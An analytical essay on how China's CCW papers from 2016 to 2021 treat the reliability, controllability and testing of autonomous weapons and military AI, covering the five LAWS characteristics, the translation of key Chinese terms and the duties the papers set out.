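# Testing and reliability in China's diplomatic papers on military AI

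## The weapons convention, China's papers and what testing a weapon means

Autonomous weapons select and attack targets without further human approval once a person has activated them. Only some rely on artificial intelligence. A remotely piloted drone whose operator makes every targeting decision is not an autonomous weapon, as News' *Why is the world struggling to regulate ‘killer robots’?* (2026) notes. Diplomats usually speak of lethal autonomous weapons systems, or LAWS, but disagree about what the phrase covers.

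Governments have discussed autonomous weapons at United Nations meetings in Geneva since 2014. Since 2016 China has submitted papers to those meetings on how states should govern these weapons, and on military AI more broadly. In the papers Chinese diplomats ask for weapons that are reliable, controllable and under human control. An army would have to test a weapon to know whether it had those properties, but the diplomats have written very little about testing. To judge how much that matters, readers need some background on the forum, how militaries test weapons, and a few Chinese words whose meaning shifts in translation.

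### The convention and its expert group

The forum is the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW), which states adopted in 1980 and which came into force in 1983. Its purpose is to ban or restrict weapons that cause needless suffering to combatants or strike civilians indiscriminately, according to *The Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons* by the UN Office for Disarmament Affairs (UNODA). The convention itself contains only general provisions. The restrictions are in five protocols, which cover fragments that X-rays cannot find in the body, mines and booby traps, incendiary weapons, blinding lasers, and explosives left behind after a war. Any party may propose another protocol at any time. China's *Working paper* (2025) for that year's meeting of the parties notes early on that China belongs to the convention and all five protocols.

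The CCW's 128 parties decide by consensus, so any one of them can block a decision, as Jamaica Gleaner's *Nations agree to extend talks on AI killer robots* (2026) explained. This practice has a thin legal basis. Rosert (2021), in *Majorities, Not Consensus*, traces it to 1980, when the delegates adopted the convention without a vote because they could not agree on how to vote. The rule on decisions in the CCW's *Draft Rules of Procedure of the Third Review Conference* (2006) does not mention consensus and only refers delegates to Article 8 of the convention. Under that article, Rosert explains, states adopt new protocols in the same way they adopted the convention. UN lawyers advised in 1995 that the conference could choose another procedure, but the parties still work by consensus. Governments that wanted to ban anti-personnel mines and cluster munitions gave up on the CCW and wrote separate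 treaties in 1997 and 2008.

The parties set up a Group of Governmental Experts on autonomous weapons (the "expert group" from here on), which took over from informal talks in 2017. Any party may take part. The group's mandate, reproduced in CCW's *Final report* (2025), explicitly requires it to work and adopt its report by consensus. Its task was to formulate "a set of elements of an instrument, without prejudging its nature", which leaves open whether the result would be binding. The group adopted its final report on 4 September 2026, according to Prompt Media's *ONU discută reglementarea armelor autonome bazate pe inteligență artificială* (2026). In November the Review Conference, which the parties hold every five years, gave the group two more years to develop an instrument and recommend its legal form, according to News' *UN sees progress on autonomous weapons regulation* (2026).

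The documents from this process differ in whose views they represent. A position paper states one government's policy and needs no other government's agreement. China's 2021 paper on military AI is an example. A working paper is submitted to a particular meeting and has the letters WP in its UN document number. It also commits only the states that signed it. UNODA's page for the expert group's 2022 session lists China's working paper among the submissions from states, separately from the group's own report. A consensus report is a text that no delegation blocked. It is good evidence of what every government present could tolerate but rather poor evidence of what China wanted, since a given sentence may have come from Brazil or the United States and the Chinese delegation may only have accepted it.

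### Who speaks and who tests

The foreign ministry speaks for China in Geneva, and its Arms Control Department handles the subject. The department's director-general, Sun Xiaobo, led the Chinese delegation to the General Assembly's disarmament committee in October 2026, according to Xinhua's *Chinese envoy blasts U.S. obsession with absolute strategic advantages at UNGA* (2026). China's regular speaker is the ambassador for disarmament affairs. Shen Jian still held that post when he addressed UN talks on military AI on 15 June 2026, according to Fudan University's *Chinese Ambassador for Disarmament Affairs Shen Jian Addresses UN Informal Exchanges* (2026). Global Times' *China rejects US-led statement on missile test notification, warns against ‘political manipulation’* (2026) shows that Li Chijiang was speaking under the same title by 11 August.

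The equipment system of the People's Liberation Army (PLA), which develops, buys and accepts hardware, is responsible for testing weapons. It answers to the Central Military Commission, which commands China's armed forces, and has its own testing rules. Diplomats who write that weapons must be reliable are not giving instructions to test ranges, so evidence that the PLA tests for reliability has to come from the PLA's rules and from what its engineers publish.

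### Testing one weapon

A military uses test and evaluation to decide whether a system meets its requirements and may enter service. Testing produces data from a flight, a firing or a simulation, and evaluators then judge what the data mean.

A weapon can be autonomous in the sense above without using machine learning. One example is a small drone that attacks radars. A crew launches it towards an area, where it circles for up to two hours and searches for radar signals. When it picks up a signal that matches an entry in its stored library of enemy radars, it dives at the source.

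Engineers begin with verification, which means checking whether the drone matches its specification. If the specification calls for detecting a certain radar at 20 kilometres and striking within five metres of it, they measure the detection range and the miss distance. In validation, they check whether a drone that matches its specification does what its users need. Enemy crews switch their radars off, move them and set up decoys. A drone can meet its specification and still be useless against such crews, because whoever wrote the specification assumed the radar would stay on.

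Performance trials and operational trials differ in who flies the drone and where. In a performance trial, specialists fly it on an instrumented range and change one thing at a time, such as the distance or the signal strength, so that they can tell what caused a miss. In an operational trial, ordinary soldiers use it alongside other equipment in close to real conditions, including fatigue, bad weather and jamming. Verification relies mostly on performance trials and validation mostly on operational ones, though the match is loose.

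Reliability here means the probability that the drone completes its task under stated conditions for a stated time, and an army can calculate how many flights it needs to demonstrate it. Suppose the requirement is nine successes in ten. If the true probability of success were exactly 0.9, the chance of *n* successes in a row would be 0.9ⁿ, which falls below 10 per cent at *n* = 22. After 22 flights without a failure, the army can therefore claim with 90 per cent confidence that reliability is at least 0.9. For a requirement of 99 in 100, the same calculation gives 230 flights. The calculation assumes that every flight tests the same drone, that flights do not affect one another, and that the conditions resemble those of war.

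Legal review is a separate exercise that uses the same data. Under Article 36 of Additional Protocol I to the Geneva Conventions, to which China is a party, a state that develops or acquires a new weapon must determine whether international law would forbid its use in some or all circumstances. For the drone, a reviewer would want to know how often it mistakes a civilian airport's radar for a military one, and whether the crew can confine it to an area without airports. An excellent hit rate does not settle either point. The treaty prescribes no method for the review, and a state need not publish the result, so outsiders may be unable to tell how thoroughly a government has reviewed a weapon. Bruun reports in *Intergovernmental efforts to address the challenges posed by autonomous weapon systems* that the expert group agreed in 2021 that autonomous weapons pose specific problems for such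 reviews and that states would gain from sharing good practice. The delegations disagreed about whether reviews should follow international standards or stay at each state's discretion, and India insisted that they are a national matter.

The drone could use a neural network instead of a signal library. Engineers train this kind of program on thousands of recorded signals until it tells radar types apart. Verification then becomes harder, because an engineer can check a library entry by entry but cannot tell what a network will do with a signal outside the set used to measure its error rate. Performance trials also lose some of their value. A trained network may change its answer abruptly after a small change in its input, so good results at 10 and 20 kilometres no longer guarantee a good result at 15. Validation suffers most where the battlefield differs from the training recordings, and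 an enemy has good reason to make it differ. Even a large operational trial samples only a few of the situations that soldiers will meet.

All of this assumes that the engineers freeze the network before delivery. A drone that keeps learning in service raises a more basic problem. If it updates itself after the fifteenth flight, the army has fifteen flights of one version and seven of another, and the calculation above supports no claim about either. The operational trial and the legal review both covered a version that no longer exists. Somebody has to decide how large a change requires new tests, and who will check for such changes. Chinese diplomats call part of this problem "evolution", meaning that a weapon learns from its surroundings in a way that exceeds human expectations.

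### The Chinese words

China's papers repeatedly use the formula 安全、可靠、可控, roughly "safe, reliable, controllable". The best public guide to it is a 2024 glossary from Tsinghua University's Center for International Security and Strategy (CISS), published in Chinese as *人工智能术语研究阶段性成果* and in English as *Interim Findings on Artificial Intelligence Terms*. Its fourteen contributors include two professors from the PLA's National University of Defense Technology and two retired researchers from the PLA's National Defense University. Their involvement gives the glossary some standing, but it is an interim academic document that the PLA has not adopted as doctrine.

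The Chinese word 安全 (*anquan*) covers both safety and security, which English speakers and testers treat separately. A safety test looks for accidents, such as a drone exploding while its crew handles it. A security test needs someone to play an attacker, for example by trying to take over the drone's radio link. A demand that weapons be 安全 could mean either or both. In the English glossary, CISS uses "secure" for 安全 in one entry and "safely" in another.

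The translation of 可控 (*kekong*) also varies, appearing as both "manageable" and "controllably" in the same English document. Someone reading only the English might look for a distinction between a manageable weapon and a controllable one that the Chinese doesn't make. "Manageable" is also the weaker word, since it can describe a problem that people merely cope with.

可靠 (*kekao*) is easy to translate as "reliable" but harder to define. CISS describes reliability as an AI system's ability to operate consistently in line with its intended goals and to achieve the desired results "under various conditions". The entry gives no probability, duration or list of conditions, all of which an engineer would ask for. It also includes some resistance to malicious attack and a fallback for serious failures, which a test engineer would normally classify as security and safety. The terms in the formula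 therefore overlap, and a state could use evidence about one to claim that it had met another.

In the footnotes to the Chinese version, CISS cites a national standard of AI terms and a guide to standards on AI ethics as its sources for reliability. Neither sets rules for testing weapons. For controllability, it cites the foreign ministry's own papers, including the 2021 position paper. The glossary is therefore a fair guide to what the diplomats mean by controllability, but it is not independent evidence that the military measures it.

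The glossary is also of little help on testing. "Verification and validation" (验证与确认) appears as one stage in the life of an AI system, in a passage borrowed from an international standard, and CISS defines neither term. The same pair of Chinese words also appears under "target confirmation", where the AI system verifies and confirms what a target is before an attack. A call for verification in a Chinese text may therefore refer to confirming a target rather than testing a weapon, and readers can tell which only from the context.

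### Control, suspension and judgment

CISS equates controllability with "human control". Under its very broad definition, people must apply their judgment in the research, development, deployment and use of a system so that they can direct, supervise, evaluate, intervene in, suspend or terminate what it does. This definition combines two narrower ideas that are better kept separate.

Human suspension is the power to halt a weapon at any time. For the radar-hunting drone, this requires a radio link, an abort command and a drone that responds to it. Testers can measure it fairly directly by sending the command a few hundred times, with and without jamming, and recording how often and how quickly the drone breaks off. The glossary's Chinese entry on "acceptable" autonomous weapons requires that people be able to halt the weapon's operation at any time (可随时中止). The English version reads "human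 intervention at any time", which is vaguer because changing the target is also an intervention. The Chinese word 中止 means to suspend, while 终止, which sounds identical, means to end for good.

Human judgment is a person's assessment of whether and how to use force. An officer with an abort button who is watching forty drones at once can suspend an attack but has hardly any chance to exercise judgment. If a commander studies the area for a day, rules out civilian radars and then launches a drone that nobody can recall, the commander has exercised judgment but cannot suspend the attack. Human control is broader and may include both judgment and the power to suspend an attack, along with limits on where the drone flies, for how long and against what.

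The distinction has also divided the expert group. Bruun reports that in 2021 delegations argued over whether the law of war requires human "control", "judgement" or "involvement". Most preferred "control", but Canada, Israel and the United States were among those who kept it out of the agreed text. Testing the abort link would not by itself show that any of these requirements had been met. To find out whether officers can exercise judgment, testers have to show them realistic screens under time pressure, mix wrong targets in with the right ones, and count how many of the wrong ones the officers catch.

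## The 2016 and 2018 papers and the five characteristics of LAWS

### The 2016 paper

China's first paper on autonomous weapons, the *position paper submitted by the Chinese delegation to CCW 5th Review Conference* (December 2016), is little more than a page long. It observes that states had no agreed definition of LAWS and that most of them denied such systems existed. It calls for a definition before anything else, one that would settle how to grade levels of autonomy, how autonomy differs from automation and remote control, and what part people play. The human role, it says, "requires a strict definition", which "such vague concepts as 'human judgement' or 'meaningful human control'" could not replace.

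This complaint has some merit, because a tester who knows only that control must be "meaningful" doesn't know what to measure. But China did not supply the strict definition either.

China accepted that the Geneva Conventions and their protocols govern the use of LAWS in principle, but gave reasons to doubt that the weapons could comply. It doubted that they could tell lawful targets from unlawful ones, and said they were incapable of "proportionate decisions", meaning decisions about whether the expected harm to civilians is excessive relative to the military gain. It also said it would be hard to hold anyone accountable for what they did. The next part of the paper goes further on distinction, stating that such systems "cannot effectively distinguish between soldiers and civilians". Testers could investigate the initial doubt by presenting a system with soldiers and civilians in different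 clothing, light and postures and counting its mistakes. The flat statement needs results from such trials to support it, and the paper contains none. China could hardly have had any, since nobody had defined the weapons and most states said they did not exist.

The diplomats also saw a "positive role" for legal reviews of new weapons but argued that they would not be enough, because each state conducts them differently and the findings are not binding. China supported a binding protocol on the use of LAWS rather than common standards for reviews and the test data behind them. The protocol would be similar to the CCW's 1995 protocol on blinding lasers, which bans the use and transfer of lasers specifically designed to blind people permanently, but not their production. Until states found a solution, China asked them to be cautious in using LAWS, especially around civilians.

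### The April 2018 paper

The expert group's chair asked governments to submit papers in preparation for the 2018 sessions, according to Wareham's *Report on Activities* (2018), an account of the April meeting for the Campaign to Stop Killer Robots. China submitted a position paper (UN document CCW/GGE.1/2018/WP.7). The group first discussed how to characterise the weapons, and the speaker lists in Reaching Critical Will's *Statements from the 2018 CCW Group of Governmental Experts* (2018) put China first among the delegations in that debate.

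Elsa Kania, an American researcher on Chinese military strategy, compared the two papers a few days later in *China's Strategic Ambiguity and Shifting Approach to Lethal Autonomous Weapons Systems* (Kania, 2018). She found that the 2018 paper no longer supported a binding protocol. China now asked only for "full consideration of the applicability of general legal norms". It also warned against any "prejudged outcome" that might hold back the development of AI.

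The main addition was a definition of LAWS by five characteristics: lethality, autonomy, impossibility of termination, indiscriminate effect and evolution. Kania reads the list as cumulative, so a weapon that lacks any one of the five is not a LAWS. Gerald Mako reads it the same way in the Lieber Institute's *Human Oversight with Chinese Characteristics* (2026), where he discusses China's reuse of the list in 2022. On this reading, an evaluator has to prove all five characteristics to place a weapon inside the definition but disprove only one to place it outside.

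Testing a weapon for the five characteristics is much harder than it sounds. Some of them concern what a weapon can do, which testers can prove with one demonstration. Others concern what it does in every case, or what nobody can ever do to it. No number of trials can prove that a weapon has these characteristics, though one counterexample can prove that it doesn't.

### Checking the five characteristics

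**Lethality** means that the weapon carries a sufficient payload to kill. Testers can check this on a range by detonating the warhead among panels that record blast and fragments. The radar-hunting drone would qualify easily, because a charge that wrecks a radar also kills the crew beside it. Systems without a charge are harder to classify. A reconnaissance drone that sends a target's coordinates to a gun, for example, qualifies only if the evaluator counts the gun as part of the system, and more test firings can't settle that question.

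**Autonomy** means the "absence of human intervention and control during the entire process of executing a task". An evaluator can check for this in a log of every command the weapon receives, but must first decide when the task begins. The radar-hunting drone may well complete its task without human intervention if the task begins at launch. But if the task includes planning, hardly any weapon would be autonomous in China's sense, and the drone is not, because a person chose its search area and loaded its signal library.

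The log also doesn't show what the operator was able to do. If an operator watches a hundred flights with a working radio link and never touches the controls, the log contains no interventions, although the operator could have intervened every time. The evaluator therefore has to inspect the design as well.

**Impossibility of termination** means that once the device has started, "there is no way to terminate" it. One successful abort would disprove this, but no number of failed aborts can prove it, because an untried method, such as a signal on another frequency, might still work. China presumably meant that the makers gave the user no means of stopping the weapon, since no drone fits the literal description. Every drone runs out of fuel, and an air defence crew can shoot it down before then. Engineers can check whether the user has a means of stopping the weapon without flying it, by looking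 for a receiver, a timer and the code that would act on them.

Even the sensible reading has odd results. An artillery shell meets the criterion because nobody can recall it, but a drone whose abort command works one time in ten does not, although few commanders would call that drone controllable. China set no required success rate, so a single successful abort counts as much as the 230 faultless trials that would support a claim of 99 per cent reliability.

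**Indiscriminate effect** means that the device will kill and maim "regardless of conditions, scenarios and targets". Testers cannot prove this, because they would have to try every condition, scenario and target. It is very easy to disprove. If a radar-hunting drone circles for two hours without diving because it detects no matching signal, its behaviour depends at least partly on conditions, even though the same drone might attack any civilian airport radar it detects.

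The law of war defines indiscriminate attacks more broadly than China does. Under Additional Protocol I, an attack is indiscriminate if it uses a weapon that cannot be directed at a specific military objective. Such a weapon could still fall outside China's definition if it holds fire in some conditions.

Testers can estimate an error rate using the same calculation as for reliability. If the drone ignores civilian radars in all of 300 trials, they can claim with 95 per cent confidence that it attacks radars of those kinds less than 1 per cent of the time in similar conditions. China's wording includes no rate to compare that with.

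**Evolution** is the most demanding of the five characteristics. China describes a device that learns on its own through contact with its environment and expands its functions "in a way exceeding human expectations". An evaluator would have to check separately whether the weapon learns, whether it gains functions, and whether those gains exceed what people expected.

Learning is the easiest to check. Engineers copy the drone's software before and after a flight and compare the two. If the network's numerical settings are identical, training has not changed it, but the drone may still have learned in another way. A commenter on the blog post *China's position on autonomous weapons* asked how the fifth characteristic applies to systems with external memory or the ability to learn from a few examples. A drone could keep its network frozen but store notes on each flight in a separate file and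 behave differently because of them, so the comparison has to include everything the drone stores.

To check for new functions, testers run the same tasks before and after a period of service. They can find only the functions they thought to test for, so unchanged results don't prove that the weapon can't acquire new ones. Engineers can give stronger assurance by preventing anything the weapon stores from changing in service, then testing that safeguard.

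Testers can show that the drone exceeded expectations only if those expectations were written down before the trial. Otherwise, if the drone attacks a new type of radar, a developer can say that the team expected it, and nobody can contradict them. A usable record would name whose expectations count, since the designer of a network and the officer who launches the drone expect different things. It would also set limits, for example that after fifteen flights the drone may recognise up to three more military radars but will attack nothing outside a given frequency band. Anyone could then verify that an attack outside the band exceeded expectations.

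Such a record also gives developers a reason to make vague forecasts. If a developer predicts only that the drone "may adapt to its surroundings", almost nothing the drone does can exceed that prediction, which makes it easier to keep the weapon outside the definition. A rule based on such records would have to require narrow forecasts, but China's description doesn't mention forecasts.

A broader definition would spare evaluators most of this work. In *红十字国际委员会关于自主武器系统的观点*, a paper on its views of autonomous weapons, the International Committee of the Red Cross (2016) counts as autonomous any weapon that can select and attack targets without human intervention. The committee acknowledged that this definition covers some weapons already in service and saw that as an advantage, because governments can then judge real technology. The radar-hunting drone would count. An evaluator would still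 have to decide what human intervention means, but would not need to prove that a weapon cannot be stopped or that it behaves in ways its makers did not expect.

### Human control and civilians in 2018

China returned to the human role in the 2018 paper. In a line that Kania quotes, it described human-machine interaction as "conducive to the prevention of indiscriminate killing and maiming" that results from a "breakaway from human control". This expectation is reasonable, and testers could check it by running a system against the same targets with and without an operator and comparing the number of wrong attacks. The difference might be small if the operator is tired and approves every target on the screen.

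The 2018 paper still lacked the strict definition that China had demanded in 2016. The second characteristic describes only the extreme case in which people do nothing during the entire task. It gives no guidance on a weapon whose operator glances at a screen once an hour, or on how an evaluator should compare that operator with one who approves every shot.

After two years of talks, other governments had not resolved the vagueness China had complained about either. Wareham reports that the chair's summary of the April meeting recorded that delegations reaffirmed the importance of "human control, supervision, oversight or judgement" in the use of lethal force, and that "meaningful human control" and "human judgment" needed further elaboration.

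Kania reports that China again raised concern about whether LAWS can distinguish civilians from soldiers, and asked all countries to refrain from indiscriminate use against civilians. Whether LAWS could make this distinction was at least a factual question in 2016, when they had no definition. The 2018 paper defined them as weapons that attack regardless of the target, so they fail to distinguish by definition, and no trial could show otherwise. An autonomous weapon that reliably recognised civilians would not answer China's concern about LAWS, because it would not meet the 2018 definition.

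A narrower definition of LAWS leaves more weapons to national reviews, which China had called inadequate in 2016. A binding protocol on LAWS would not cover a weapon with only four of the five characteristics, so the state that built it would have to judge it under existing law. Some governments were willing to discuss how they do this. Reaching Critical Will's *Documents from the 2018 CCW Group of Governmental Experts* (2018) lists an Argentine paper on strengthening reviews and an Australian paper on Australia's own process. By contrast, Mako writes for the Lieber Institute that outsiders can see very little of China's reviews, though he adds that other major powers also share little about their weapons.

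### Kania's charge of strategic ambiguity

On 13 April 2018, the last day of the meeting, the Chinese delegation said it wanted to negotiate a new CCW protocol to ban the use of fully autonomous lethal weapons. That day, the Campaign to Stop Killer Robots (2018) added China to its list of countries calling for a ban, which had grown to 26. But Wareham reports that when campaigners asked the delegation what it meant, the diplomats said they supported a ban on use but not on development or production. The campaign's list of 21 May has an asterisk beside China's name.

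Also on 13 April, the Chinese air force released details of a forthcoming contest to evaluate fully autonomous drone swarms and explore new ideas for fighting with them. Kania compared the two announcements and concluded that China's diplomatic commitment was unlikely to stop it from building such weapons. She described its position as "strategic ambiguity" and said it seemed to prefer keeping its options open. In her view, a ban on weapons with all five characteristics could be symbolic while implicitly legitimising the rest, including highly autonomous weapons with a failsafe. She also suggested that China might hope to pressure the United States and other democracies, where the public is more sensitive to the issue.

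The coincidence of dates is the weakest part of her case. The air force and the diplomats answer to different authorities, and a contest to evaluate swarms does not breach a ban on using them in war. China had also limited its proposal to a ban on use as early as 2016, and it confirmed this limit in 2018 when campaigners asked. It was fairly candid about the limit, although the ban would have done little to restrain its engineers.

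Her comparison of the texts is more persuasive. China supported a binding protocol in 2016, left that support out of a paper in April 2018, and announced a few days later that it wanted to negotiate one. Someone who read only the paper could have understood Chinese policy differently from someone who heard the announcement.

Kania also contrasted the five characteristics with a 2011 PLA dictionary, which defines an artificial intelligence weapon as one that uses AI to pursue, distinguish and destroy enemy targets automatically. Such a weapon would fall outside the diplomats' definition because it distinguishes between targets. The military therefore had a name for weapons that a ban on LAWS, as China defines them, would not cover. This doesn't prove bad faith, because the dictionary defines a broader class of weapon and predates the Geneva talks.

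Some later evidence supports the same conclusion. Time reported in 2019 that Chinese delegates were coy in Geneva and contributed the minimum, and quoted a campaigner who thought they were content to let Russia obstruct the talks. That description doesn't fit the 2018 sessions well, since Reaching Critical Will lists about a dozen Chinese interventions on 30 and 31 August, when delegations were arguing over the group's report. However, the list shows only how often delegations spoke. Carrozza and Sverdrup-Thygeson (2026), in *China and the Ethics of Military AI*, studied official, military and academic writing within China and also found a strategic use of ambiguity, which they explained as a way of balancing international cooperation with national security.

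### The delegates' reply

Qiao-Franco and Bode (2023), in *Weaponised Artificial Intelligence and Chinese Practices of Human–Machine Interaction*, argue that China supports a legal ban on LAWS while promoting a narrow understanding of what they are. In a passage reproduced in *China's position on autonomous weapons*, they write that the five characteristics set "an extremely high threshold" for regulation. Chinese delegates to the expert group told them in interviews that they did not consider the definition narrow. The delegates expected rapid technical progress to soon produce weapons with no human oversight, especially in advanced countries such as the United States.

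Their reply deserves some weight. States sometimes ban a weapon before armies adopt it, as they did with blinding lasers in the protocol that China cited in 2016. Russia (2018) also set a high threshold, wanting to exclude existing military systems from the category even when they were highly autonomous.

But the delegates defended only one of the five characteristics. An army could soon field a weapon that no human oversees, and it would still fall outside the definition if it held fire in some conditions, had a working abort command, or never learned anything its makers had not foreseen. To answer the criticism, the delegates would need to explain why any army would want a weapon with all five characteristics, which its own commanders could not stop. Kania doubted that the PLA would want such a weapon, given how much its leaders value centralised control.

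## The 2021 position paper on military AI

Li Song, then China's ambassador for disarmament affairs, submitted a position paper on military AI on 13 December 2021, the opening day of the CCW's Sixth Review Conference in Geneva. According to Xinhua, he described it as China's first proposal for regulating military uses of AI and the first of its kind under the convention. Governments, including China's, had already submitted many papers on LAWS, so the second claim is true only if a paper on military AI in general counts as a different kind.

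The *Position Paper of the People’s Republic of China on Regulating Military Applications* (2021), from China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs, has a wider subject than China's 2018 definition of lethal autonomous weapons systems (LAWS), which covered almost no real weapon. The English text does not contain the words "lethal" and "autonomous" or the five characteristics that defined LAWS in 2018. It refers to "relevant weapon systems" without explaining which systems are relevant. The phrase could cover anything that uses AI, including radar-hunting drones, or only the systems that a government chooses to count.

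The paper has eight headings. Under the first two, which deal with strategic security and military policy, China asks countries not to seek absolute military advantage and not to use AI to start wars. The last two concern the negotiation of rules and developing countries' access to technology. Most of the material relevant to evaluation is under technological security, research and development, and risk management.

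Under law and ethics, China also asks countries to make sure that new weapons and their "methods or means of warfare" comply with the law of war. The wording is close to Article 36, but the 2021 English text doesn't mention legal reviews, which China had judged inadequate in 2016. Still, a government could hardly ensure compliance without reviewing the weapon somehow.

### Duties and verbs

The table covers the clauses under the three headings that bear on evaluation, using the ministry's English wording.

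| Clause | Who must act | Strength of the verb | Measure, threshold, test or verifier |
|---|---|---|---|
| Improve "security, reliability and manageability" | Countries | Moderate: "need to keep improving" | None |
| Build capacity for "assessment, management and control" of AI security | Countries | Moderate: "need to" | Assessment, but no method, pass mark or assessor |
| Keep weapons under human control | No actor named | Strong: "must be" | None |
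| Make human suspension possible at any time | No actor named | Strong, but only a duty to try: "efforts must be made" | "At any time", but no success rate or test |
| Protect AI data | No actor named | Strong: "must be guaranteed" | None |
| Restrict military use of AI data | No actor named | Weak: "should be" | None |
| Restrain research and development | Countries | Moderate: "need to" | None; each state restrains itself |
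| Provide human-machine interaction across the life cycle | Countries | Moderate, limited by "necessary" | None |
| Treat humans as the final subject of responsibility | Countries | Moderate: "need to adhere to the principle" | None |
| Establish accountability for AI | Countries | Moderate: "need to" | None |
| Train operators | Countries | Moderate, limited by "necessary" | None |
| Regulate by tier and category | Countries | Moderate: "need to" | No tiers or criteria |
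| Avoid premature use | Countries | Moderate: "need to" | Implies a threshold of maturity but gives none |
| Study risks and limit proliferation | Countries | Weak: "should" | None |

The difference between "need to" and "should" carries little weight, because the translators may simply have varied their English. In the English text of the 2021 paper, countries "need to" develop military AI in a prudent and responsible manner. China (2022) made the same appeal with "should". A similar sentence in the Chinese text of the Global AI Governance Initiative, which China announced in 2023, has 应该 ("should").

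The 2021 position paper uses "must" three times, each time under technological security and never with a country as its subject. A reader can infer that each government is responsible for its own weapons, but the paper doesn't name any ministry, army or other body responsible for these duties.

The paper's English text contains neither "test" nor "verification". The nearest word is "assessment", which may correspond to 评估, a common Chinese word for both assessment and evaluation. Ma Shengkun, deputy director of the foreign ministry's Arms Control Department, had recommended stronger "evaluation and supervision of AI technology" at a Tsinghua forum earlier that month, according to *The China AI and Autonomy Report* (2021), a newsletter from the American research organisation CNA. So the department was already considering evaluation when it submitted the paper. Neither the English wording nor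 later Chinese statements that echo parts of the paper show whether the Chinese text includes a word for testing, such as 试验 or 测试.

Those later statements still help to check the translation, because the ministry tends to reuse its phrases. They give a fair idea of the probable Chinese wording in several places, although the diplomats could have changed their phrasing after 2021.

### Technological security

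The first duty under this heading is to "keep improving" three properties of AI technologies, including reliability. China set no minimum level of reliability, so an army could comply by raising its drone's success rate from 50 per cent to 51. Under a literal reading, an army with a perfectly reliable drone could not comply, because the drone's reliability could not improve.

"Manageability" probably translates 可控性 (controllability). The 2023 initiative uses a nearly identical phrase, 不断提升人工智能技术的安全性、可靠性、可控性 (keep raising the security, reliability and controllability of AI technologies). China then added fairness to the list. If the 2021 Chinese text uses the same word, the English translation is softer than the original.

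The 2021 position paper contains two requirements that fit together awkwardly: countries need to improve controllability gradually, but weapons must already be under human control. A state could satisfy both by setting a level of controllability above which a weapon counts as controlled and then continuing to improve beyond it, but China gave no such level.

The next duty is to enhance "capacities for the assessment, management and control of AI security". A government could do this by opening a laboratory, hiring engineers and equipping a test range, yet still field a drone that none of the engineers had examined. The clause also leaves it unclear whether the laboratory should study safety or security. In 2025, China sent the UN a submission, *中国根据联大第79/239(2024)号决议就人工智能军事应用机遇和挑战问题提交的文件*, which lists the paper's headings in Chinese and uses 安全 for both strategic "security" and technological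 "security". Only "security" makes sense in the strategic heading, but "safety" would fit the technological one at least as well.

The paper's strongest sentence about weapons is that relevant systems "must be under human control". China did not define control, and governments had no common definition it could use. Three researchers writing for CISS in 2023 noted that CCW members understood the technical, operational and decision-making sides of control differently. Two governments could therefore endorse China's sentence even if one built a drone whose commander only chooses the search area and the other built one that needs an operator to approve the target.

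Later Chinese wording is somewhat firmer. In November 2023 Wu Qian, a spokesman for China's defence ministry, spoke of ensuring that such weapons are "always" (永远) under human control. In its 2025 submission, China asked states to ensure (确保) that people control relevant weapon systems. The 2021 English text includes neither "ensure" nor "always". It is hard to tell whether the translators dropped these words or the diplomats added them later.

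#### Control and suspension

The sentence on human control continues, "efforts must be made to ensure human suspension at any time". Although both duties use "must", this second one is weaker because it requires only effort. A government can meet it even if nobody can stop the weapon, whereas a government whose weapon escapes human control has failed in the first duty however hard it tried.

International lawyers call a duty to ensure an outcome an obligation of result, and a duty to make efforts toward it an obligation of conduct. A position paper creates no legal obligation, but the distinction shows what evidence each kind of commitment would require. Suppose an army sends its drone an abort command in 200 trials and the drone breaks off its attack in 120. If the army had a duty to ensure suspension, the 80 failures would show a breach. Since it has only a duty to make efforts, it can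 answer with a budget for better receivers and a plan to install them. An evaluator would mainly be judging the engineers' diligence, not the trial results.

There may have been a practical reason for the softer phrase. Enemies jam radio links, mountains block them, and a missile two seconds from its target leaves little time for anyone to react. An absolute duty to make suspension possible at any time would rule out many weapons that armies already use, so few governments would accept it. Chinese diplomats could have made the duty apply only in stated conditions, or only up to a stated point in the attack. Instead, they kept the very demanding standard of "at any time" and required only that governments try to meet it.

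China therefore applied the stricter requirement to what is harder to test. It insisted on human control, although governments still disputed what that meant, but asked only for efforts to ensure that humans could suspend a system, an ability testers can measure fairly directly.

It is also unclear whether the first half already covers the second. If human control includes the power to stop a weapon, as CISS's 2024 glossary later suggested, a weapon that nobody can stop already violates the first half, and the second half's reference to efforts adds nothing. Otherwise, a commander's decision to launch may be enough to count as control. Wu's 2023 statement and China's 2025 passage on human control don't settle the question, because neither mentions suspension.

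The last sentence under this heading concerns data. Data security "must be guaranteed", which is the firmest wording in the paper. By comparison, the paper calls only for efforts to ensure that a weapon can be halted. The military use of AI data "should be restricted", but the paper does not specify which data or which uses. A broad restriction could make testing harder, because engineers need recordings from military radars to find out how often a neural network confuses those radars with civilian ones.

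### Research and development

The English heading is a little misleading. In its 2025 list, China called this part of the paper 研发操作, meaning research, development and operation. That would explain why a section that seems, in English, to concern only designers includes a duty to train military operators.

China asks countries to enhance "self-restraint" in AI research and development. When he presented the paper, Li said that great powers especially should exercise restraint in developing AI weapons, according to South China Morning Post's *Time to set global rules for AI warfare*. He didn't say what they should refrain from building. Self-restraint leaves each government to judge its own conduct, so a government can claim restraint for cancelling one project even if it funds several others.

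The position paper says countries must provide "necessary human-machine interaction across the entire life cycle of weapons", after considering the combat environment and the weapon's characteristics. A weapon's life cycle normally includes testing, so the clause covers trials by implication. Considering the combat environment is also sensible, because an operator who can supervise one drone on a quiet range may be unable to supervise six under fire. Evaluators would have to reproduce combat conditions to find out.

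But interaction is easy to provide. Engineers who adjust a prototype are interacting with it, and so is a soldier who switches it on. Interaction matters only if it changes the outcome, for example by preventing an attack on the wrong radar. The word "necessary" could have suggested that standard if China had explained what the interaction was necessary for. Because it did not, each army decides how much interaction is enough.

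The phrase "final subject of responsibility" is an awkward literal translation. The 2025 Chinese text has 人类是最终责任主体, where 主体 is the party that bears responsibility. China is therefore ruling out blaming the machine. But 人类 means humankind or human beings in general, so the principle does not identify which person is responsible. If the drone destroys an airport radar, responsibility might lie with the designer who chose the training data, the official who accepted the test results or the officer who launched the drone.

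The 2021 position paper asks only that countries establish an accountability mechanism. To assign responsibility fairly after an incident involving a drone, investigators would need the drone's log and the records of its trials, including any failures that the evaluators had excused. A requirement to keep those records would have been a modest addition, and it would have brought testing into the paper.

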